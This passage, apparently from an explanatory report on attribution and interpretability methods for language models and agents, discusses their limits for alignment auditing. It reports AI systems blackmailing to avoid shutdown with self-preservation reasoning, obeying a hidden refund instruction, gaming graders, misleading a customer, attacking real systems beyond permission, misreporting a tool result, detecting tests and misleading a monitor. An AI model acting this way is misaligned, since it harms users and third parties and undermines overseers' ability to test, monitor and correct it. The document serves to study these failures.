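*A* holds the direct credit, *A*² holds the credit that passes through one intermediate piece of text, *A*³ holds the credit that passes through two, and so on. The sum of these powers ends because each piece of text can depend only on earlier pieces. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum for models that read images as well as text.

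Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not an account of the model's internal computation. One simplification is that CAGE gives no negative scores, so nothing can count against an output. If the file mentions a guarantor, which makes rejection less likely, the guarantor gets a score of zero, just like an irrelevant detail. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the explanations much worse, because the signs flip and cancel as credit passes along the trace.

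CAGE also assumes that influence is linear, so each step always passes on its credit in fixed shares. G1 might combine a number from the file with a threshold from the instruction. If the recommendation used only the threshold, CAGE would still send 90% of G1's credit to the file. As with FeatureSHAP, the prompt's shares always add up to 1, even when the model drew on its training instead.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct credit alone, using five attribution methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test added filler sentences to mathematical word problems and measured coverage, the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly an equal portion of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. For example, coverage rose from 19% to 44% with a sentence-deletion method on one of the Qwen models. The test assumes that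 the model used the sentences a person would need, which may not be true. Deletion tests don't depend on that assumption, and CAGE did better in all of those comparisons too, though by smaller average margins of 11% to 16%.

### Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue

CAGE explains a single, fixed trace. But a sentence can also matter because it sent the reasoning in one direction when the model could have gone in another. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures this by rerunning the model from different points in its trace.

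For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else there. They keep only the replacements with a clearly different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little. The importance of a sentence *S* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\bigr]$$

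This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time without it, the importance is about 0.58.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The sentences that mattered most stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model retracted an earlier step ("Wait, I made a mistake"). Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but mattered less.

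An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, made the calculations look most important. The two results are compatible because once the model has a plan, the calculation often follows almost automatically.

In one of the problems, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 needs only three (110), so the correct answer is 19. The model at first worked towards 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The interruption test doesn't detect the effect of sentence 13, because at that point the model has only decided to do the conversion and hasn't yet computed the result.

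Bogdan and colleagues checked their results from rerunning the model against a second method, which blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention aims to isolate direct effects, while rerunning the model includes indirect ones. Still, the ranking of individual sentences depends on the method.

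### When a deleted idea returns

If the lender's model doesn't mention the missed payments in its third sentence, it may mention them in its tenth. Replacing the third sentence would then hardly change the answer, even if the answer depends on the missed payments. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove an idea again each time it reappears, until it no longer does. They count how many removals this takes, and measure the idea's importance using only continuations in which it never reappears.

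Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario from earlier safety research. The model plays an office assistant with access to company emails, from which it learns that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

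Some traces contained self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These took the fewest removals to eliminate, about one to four. Their importance was negligible, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in a 50-50 yes-or-no decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. When Macar and colleagues removed each sentence only once, all the categories looked about equally important.

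The result for planning sentences partly follows from the method, since a continuation that never again plans a threatening email is unlikely to end with one. The self-preservation result doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that sentences about self-preservation did little to cause the blackmail in this scenario. But deleting them leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and those emails could influence the model even if its reasoning never mentions survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role in current models, since that question is about the models' aims and needs other evidence.

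They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A researcher who inserts handwritten text and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

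### Deleting steps from a fixed trace

Rerunning the model takes a lot of computation. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, generating 100 continuations per sentence means 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation and generates no new text. It deletes one step at a time, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and computes how likely each later step is without the deleted one. For the same trace, this takes about 150 passes through the model, one for each sentence of the prompt and the trace. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

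AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the log-probability of each step *yₜ*:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if that part is present and 0 if not. The *x*'s are parts of the prompt, the *y*'s are steps of the trace, and the weights *α* and *β* are the scores. Wei and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens in a step so that long steps don't count for more. When the software deletes only one part at a time and nothing penalises large weights, each score is the drop in log-probability from deleting that part. Like leave-one-out, AttriCoT can therefore miss results that the trace states more than once.

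Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. They deleted the top-ranked steps and measured how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 comparisons, by 3% to 19% on a set of school mathematics problems. Asking a language model to rank the steps did much worse. However, the test measures almost the same thing that AttriCoT computes, which gives AttriCoT an advantage over a method that blocks attention instead of deleting text.

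AttriCoT and resampling can give the same step different scores without either being wrong. Deleting sentence 13 from the trace about binary digits but keeping the conversion that follows leaves the answer 19 easy to reach, so AttriCoT would probably give the sentence a low score for the final answer. Resampling gives it a high score because the model usually doesn't do the conversion without it. A reader can use AttriCoT to learn how the steps of this trace fit together, and resampling to learn what could have led the model to a different answer.

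### Being in the trace, affecting the answer and giving the real reason

A sentence can appear in a model's reasoning trace without affecting its answer. If the lender's model writes "The missed payments make this a high risk", that is therefore only weak evidence that the missed payments are why it recommends rejection. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had reached their final answer. A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning in the trace either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on traces that the researchers had swapped between unrelated mathematics problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in training, although they never wrote a valid trace.

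The methods above test whether text affects the answer, in different senses:

| Method | What it changes | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Depends on the attribution method it uses | A part of the prompt influenced the output directly or through the trace, if its assumptions hold |
| *Thought Anchors* | One sentence and everything after it | Writing this sentence instead of another changed how likely each answer was |
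| *Thought Branches* | An idea, each time it returns | Traces without the idea tend to end differently |
| AttriCoT | One step, with the rest held fixed | The wording of a later step depended on this one |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting a trace short, which tests whether the model needs it, from inserting an error, which tests whether the model follows the trace when it is wrong.

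None of these tests shows that a sentence gives the real reason for the answer. Macar and colleagues demonstrate this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they found a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue it 100 times.

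The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The trace therefore affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in hinted traces, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the model seems to reason its way to the answer, but with a bias at many small steps.

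They found a similar pattern when a model decided whether to interview job applicants who had the same CV but different names. The sentences the model wrote about each applicant statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man, although models almost never mention such biases in their traces. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs.

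Whether reasoning counts as faithful therefore depends on how strict the definition is. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position, and that adding contrary reasoning can change one or the other. A trace biased by a hidden hint could meet both requirements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a trace must identify every factor that was causally important and correctly describe how they combined. A researcher can show that a trace fails by finding one missing factor, but can hardly show that none is missing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does, however, cite findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

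To check for an unstated reason, the lender can change the postcode in the file, as it would with a classifier, and compare how often newly generated assessments recommend rejection. If the rejection rate changes but the traces never mention the postcode, the traces omit a factor that affected the decision.

### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching a database, reading the result and then sending an email. The features that can receive credit include user messages, the agent's own reasoning, tool calls, tool results and stored memories. The quantity being explained is usually the probability of one particular action.

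In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal an agent's history to the model piece by piece and record how much each piece raises the log-probability of the agent's action. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. Like the counterexample to SHAP's uniqueness theorem, the method adds pieces in one fixed order, so if two pieces contain the same information, the earlier one gets the credit. Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, all of which they constructed, and compared the results with the sentences that five people considered important.

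Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, provide a much larger test, with 1,351 runs in which a language model labelled the main cause of an action and people reviewed the labels. The table shows how often two simple methods ranked that cause first:

| Action | Revealing the history in order | Removing one piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
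| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

The main cause of an action was harder to find when it was further from the action. For unsafe actions, removing one piece at a time found the main cause in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when other steps came between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have more than one plausible explanation, so part of the error may come from the labels.

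*Tokengeist* (2026) reaches distant causes by tracing credit backwards in stages, much as CAGE does. If an agent's answer depends on its own earlier summary, it next traces what the summary depended on, and continues until it reaches the original sources. On a benchmark of 685 conversations, this staged approach found 82% to 94% of the sources, compared with 11% to 38% when the attribution method processed the whole conversation at once.

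*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent to find which step caused a bad outcome. It redraws a step at random, lets the agent continue from there and measures how often the outcome still occurs. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The agent had already made the decision before it issued the refund, so blaming the issuing step would be a mistake.

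Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so harmless early steps can seem responsible. Suppose the decision step goes wrong 60% of the time. Redrawing either the lookup or the decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 60%, but redrawing the step that issues the refund leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore blames the latest step where a redraw changes the rate, which here is the decision.

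Some failures require two mistakes. In one of Shah's simulations, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one step while keeping the other mistake lowers the failure rate by 70 percentage points. Crediting each step with 70 points would total 140, but redrawing both lowers the rate by only 91. Shapley values divide the 91 points equally, and Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points, with about zero for a third step that played no part. Shah has validated the method only on simulations like this one. Rerunning real agents also requires simulated tools, because a company can't issue the same refund a hundred times.

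A single action can have several correct explanations. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may come from company policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore have the auditor ask a specific question, such as which policy governed the action or where a number came from. Their system compares the action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, an idea from contrastive explanations. It found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading commercial models they tested. The system uses small open models that read the agent's history but have no access to the agent's own model. It can therefore find where a booking number first appeared,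 but it cannot show whether the agent's model relied on the policy when it decided to cancel.

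## How interpretability and alignment problems differ between the two kinds of model

A model is aligned if it does what its developers and users want, within the limits they set. An auditor can trace an agent's action to a sentence in the prompt and still not know whether the agent acted as its developers intended. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, matters for alignment because a model can pass every test for a reason that later makes it fail.

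### What misalignment means for each kind

A classifier is misaligned when it has learned a different rule from the one its developers wanted. This can happen even when training works correctly, because training only finds a rule that fits the labels. The lender's labels, for instance, record repayment only for people who received a loan, so they contain nothing about rejected applicants who would have repaid. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, may count a refused good customer and an unpaid loan equally, even if the lender considers one worse. Even if the lender leaves race out of the data, the model can use postcode as a proxy for it. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on X-ray markers are a documented case of misalignment. Their training images came from two sources, and a rule that told the sources apart also fitted the labels.

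Language models can fail in the same ways, but their training can also cause other failures. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to train it further on grades for whole answers or finished tasks. The grades come from people, automatic tests or other language models. Whatever earns a good grade becomes more likely, even if the grader was wrong. If graders prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter. When a loan officer writes that she plans to reject an applicant, such a model may agree with her regardless of what the applicant's file contains. A loan classifier can't do this unless her opinion is one of its inputs.

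A model can also learn to game the grading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) measures a mild form of this. Anthropic used a language model to search the training episodes of its model Claude Mythos 5 for cases where the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The search flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check.

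Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February 2026, describes a test in which the model misled a customer while running a simulated vending-machine business. It promised a refund of $3.50, then argued in its reasoning against paying because "every dollar counts". Its instructions had told it to "do what it takes to maximize profits", and Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording contributed. Input attribution suits that question well, because a researcher could run the simulation many times with and without that instruction and compare how often the model cheats its customers.

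Finally, a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it, which makes every other test harder to interpret.

### Why did the models act?

The September assessment examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise, since their reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic judged this conclusion too strong because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

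The most serious case involved Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

Anthropic tested whether the model would have acted differently if it had recognized that the internet might be real. It restarted the model just before the model committed to its plan and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An attribution score based on removing this evidence would therefore be high for the model's written acknowledgment and near zero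 for its decision to go ahead.

Even with the low score, the model's actions could still have depended on whether the internet was real. When Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the system was live and public, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but for a different reason. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of reruns instead of 69%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator lowered it to zero. The two models therefore responded to different information, which an auditor couldn't have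 learned by looking only at the harm they did.

The timing of a warning also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a test that puts the warning just before the action may greatly overstate how well the same warning would work at the start of a run.

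Asking the models was less reliable. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private. Stated reasons can also have little effect on what a model does, as with the sentences about self-preservation in the blackmail scenario.

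Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single one. It found that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits reasoned with less bias, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. By contrast, a researcher could explain the newsgroup classifier's fault by counting how often "Posting" appeared in each class.

The assessment is Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic has published the reasoning and actions of Mythos 5 from its incident, and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

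### The two kinds compared

One source of the difficulty is the number of possible attribution settings. Nguyen lists one for classifiers and six for language models, three for those that generate text from left to right and three for diffusion models.

| | Classifier | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Output space | A fixed set of labels | Any text or series of actions |
| Ground truth | Labels for held-out cases, which may be flawed | Often only a grader's judgement |
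| Unit of explanation | The score for one label | A token, a whole text, a property of the text or an action |
| Typical failure | A proxy or shortcut that fails in a new setting | Flattery, gaming the grading, misleading people or acting differently in tests |
| What input attribution can show | Which columns, words or pixels moved the score | Which parts of the prompt made an output more likely |
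| What it cannot show | Whether the rule is acceptable | Whether the model would act the same way if it didn't infer a test |

The problem in the last row is the harder one. A lender who learns that its classifier relies on postcode can decide whether that is acceptable, but a developer who learns that a request led a language model to help still doesn't know under what conditions the model would stop helping.

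### Two models that respond alike

The Shapley formula contains the model only through the value function, *v*, which is calculated from the model's outputs. Suppose two models, *f* and *g*, give the same output for every version of the input that the method tries. Then

$$v_f(S) = v_g(S) \text{ for every } S, \quad\text{so}\quad \phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g) \text{ for every } i$$

If two models give the same output for every input, SHAP gives them the same scores, however differently they work inside. LIME has the same limit. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients, but these are the same for two networks whose outputs always match. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and consider it an advantage, since an explanation of a function shouldn't depend on how someone programmed it. But an alignment researcher may want to know how the model arrives at its output.

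Imagine two language models that both carry out a user's request properly in a test. One does so whenever it gets a legitimate request. The other does so because it infers a test, and would often cut corners otherwise. The prompt has two features, the request and an obviously invented company name. With invented probabilities of proper help:

| Parts of the prompt present | Model that simply helps | Model that infers a test from the name | Model that infers a test from the prompt's style |
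|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Company name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of the request** | **0.90** | **0.55** | **0.90** |
| **Shapley value of the name** | **0** | **0.35** | **0** |

If the model infers from the company name that it is being tested, this is visible in the scores: the name gets 0.35, although it should have no effect on whether the model helps. But if the model infers this from the tidy, artificial style of the whole prompt, every shortened version has that style too. The model then helps each time, and its scores match those of the model that simply helps. Deleting parts of the prompt may make the problem worse, because broken text looks less like something a real user would write.

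### Can better prompts tell them apart?

One can object that this weakness comes from the choice of inputs rather than from attribution in particular. A researcher who finds an input on which the two models act differently can tell them apart without looking inside. If no such input exists, the hidden reason can't harm anyone.

The objection is largely right, and the September assessment supports it. Changing the evidence about permission distinguished Opus 4.7's reason from Mythos 5's. But a hidden reason may not be harmless, because developers often train a model further after testing it, and two models that respond alike today may respond differently after the same additional training.

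Finding the right input is also much easier after an incident than before one. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. A researcher can find a rare difference between two models by trying enough random prompts. If the models differ on one prompt in 10,000, about 30,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. But this works only if the prompts come from a collection that contains the relevant ones, and a collection of recognisable tests doesn't contain a prompt that the model takes for real use.

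When there is a limit on how fast a classifier's output changes, querying it can provide a guarantee, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' test over a range of values. Language models have no obvious limit of this kind, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse an answer.

Models already recognise tests well enough to matter for evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Anthropic published the results. Shown two conversations, the model correctly picked the test 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, while the earlier models did so in about 11%. Researchers therefore can't conclude that the model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention one. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give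 a formal assessment because the model mentioned tests so often in Apollo's scenarios.

The attempts to recreate the September incidents in simulation ran into the same problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the models' reasoning correctly described the surroundings as fake in some way. Anthropic can't tell from this how often the newer models would do the same on real systems, and researchers can't let a model attack a real system to find out.

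### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by examining a model's internal activity, but individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using a much larger set of units, of which only about a hundred are active for each token. Many of these units correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers call them sparse features, but they are internal to the model, whereas the features that SHAP scores are inputs such as columns and words.

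An attribution graph shows how the internal features influence one another for a particular prompt. The total input to feature *t* is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *aₛ* is the activity of an earlier feature *s*, and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two. Each product is an arrow in the graph, and the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input, much as SHAP scores add up to a prediction. Some arrows start at the prompt's tokens and others end at the possible next tokens, so the graph includes a form of input attribution along with the steps in between.

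*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Input attribution could give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model had memorised the answer or worked it out. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is better evidence than the graph alone because it changed the original model rather than the imitation used to build the graph.

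Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they estimate that they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also warn that their published examples are a biased sample.

Much of the rest is unexplained because the second network is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested copies of a small model on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases, and the best copy predicted the same next token as the original for only half of them. To study a single prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match exactly. These terms have no interpretation, and they made up nearly all of the graph for one disguised request to write malware, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

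The method also holds fixed the model's attention, which controls how information moves between tokens. This allows the arrows' contributions to sum, but it hides any reasoning that depends on how the model selects where to attend. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

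People then have to interpret the resulting graph. Removing its less important parts makes it about ten times smaller and loses 20% of the behaviour it explains, but it can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers group related features by hand and name them, and the names may be wrong. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a costly second network, so a lender that uses a closed model can't apply it. Other groups can apply it to open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

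### A wrong report with two possible reasons

In a test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Internal features linked to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was deliberately misreporting the result.

An attribution graph suggested a more ordinary cause. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its answer. Input attribution could probably have found part of this, since the number should depend more on the question than on the tool's output. But it couldn't have shown that features linked to deception and false information became active after the model wrote 491. Their activation suggests that the model represented the report as misleading once it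 had written it.

The label "deception" may be inaccurate. Researchers name a feature after the kinds of text that activate it, and a feature active in texts about false statements could respond to any discrepancy between two numbers. Two other methods gave Anthropic some support for reading the answer as deceptive. Another network, trained to describe internal activity in words, described the answer that way. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

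When a model might recognise that it is being tested, researchers with access to its internals can also weaken the features that represent being tested and repeat the test, instead of searching for a prompt that looks completely real. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 in its tests for misaligned behaviour. This depends on finding the right features, because a model might also represent being tested in a form that the researchers have missed.

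### Language models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) that developers should build explanations into training, because nothing in ordinary training ties an explanation produced afterward to the model's computation. For example, a researcher may find information about a concept in a model's internal activity even though the model never uses that information.

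Guide Labs' diffusion model, Steerling-8B, contains a layer of concepts just before the output. To train it, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. Each concept adds a set amount to the logit of every possible token, so the contributions add up exactly, without a second network that imitates the model. Users can also turn a concept up or down to change the output without further training.

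Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for adding the concept layer was small and didn't grow. The layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the approach, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

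The exact sum also covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the transformer below the concept layer arrived at its concepts. Part of the prediction can bypass the labelled concepts too, although Guide Labs found that this part shrank as models grew. If a model behaved a certain way because it inferred that someone was testing it, the layer would reveal this only if the library contained such a concept and the model routed the inference through it. A lender can often read an interpretable model for tabular data from beginning to end, whereas only the last layer of this kind of language model is readable.

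### What the 2026 assessments used

Anthropic's 2026 reports give some idea of which methods a large developer uses. To assess Opus 4.6, Anthropic used trials by staff and customers, a review of the training data, automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and outside testers. Its recurring methods for looking inside the model were sparse features, attribution graphs and a network that describes internal activity in words, and did not include SHAP.

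In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that the model behaved in tests roughly like Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. This evidence pointed to the right kind of problem before the incidents became public, but the pre-release tests as a whole did not show how severe the problem was.

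The September assessment used four methods: reading the models' reasoning, asking them questions, rerunning them with edited evidence, and interpreting their internal activity. Of these, the reruns are closest to the direct queries a lender can make of a classifier.

For the internal activity, Anthropic mainly used natural language autoencoders, which produce a written explanation of a model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced them in May. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated while taking 234 of its actions, and for 44 of those actions the explanation indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the autoencoders' explanations can contain fabrications. An explanation that the model was "building a justification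 for continuing" may also only restate the text, in which the model was arguing for continuing.

Anthropic trusts the models' reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The incidents give some reason to doubt that ranking, since the reasoning misled both Anthropic's own analysis in July and an automatic monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

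Most of the figures in the assessment also depend on language models that Anthropic used as graders, and its researchers couldn't check every judgement by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions, such as reruns with and without a notice about permission, more than any single rate. A grader that is too strict or too lenient may distort both sides of a comparison similarly.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents.
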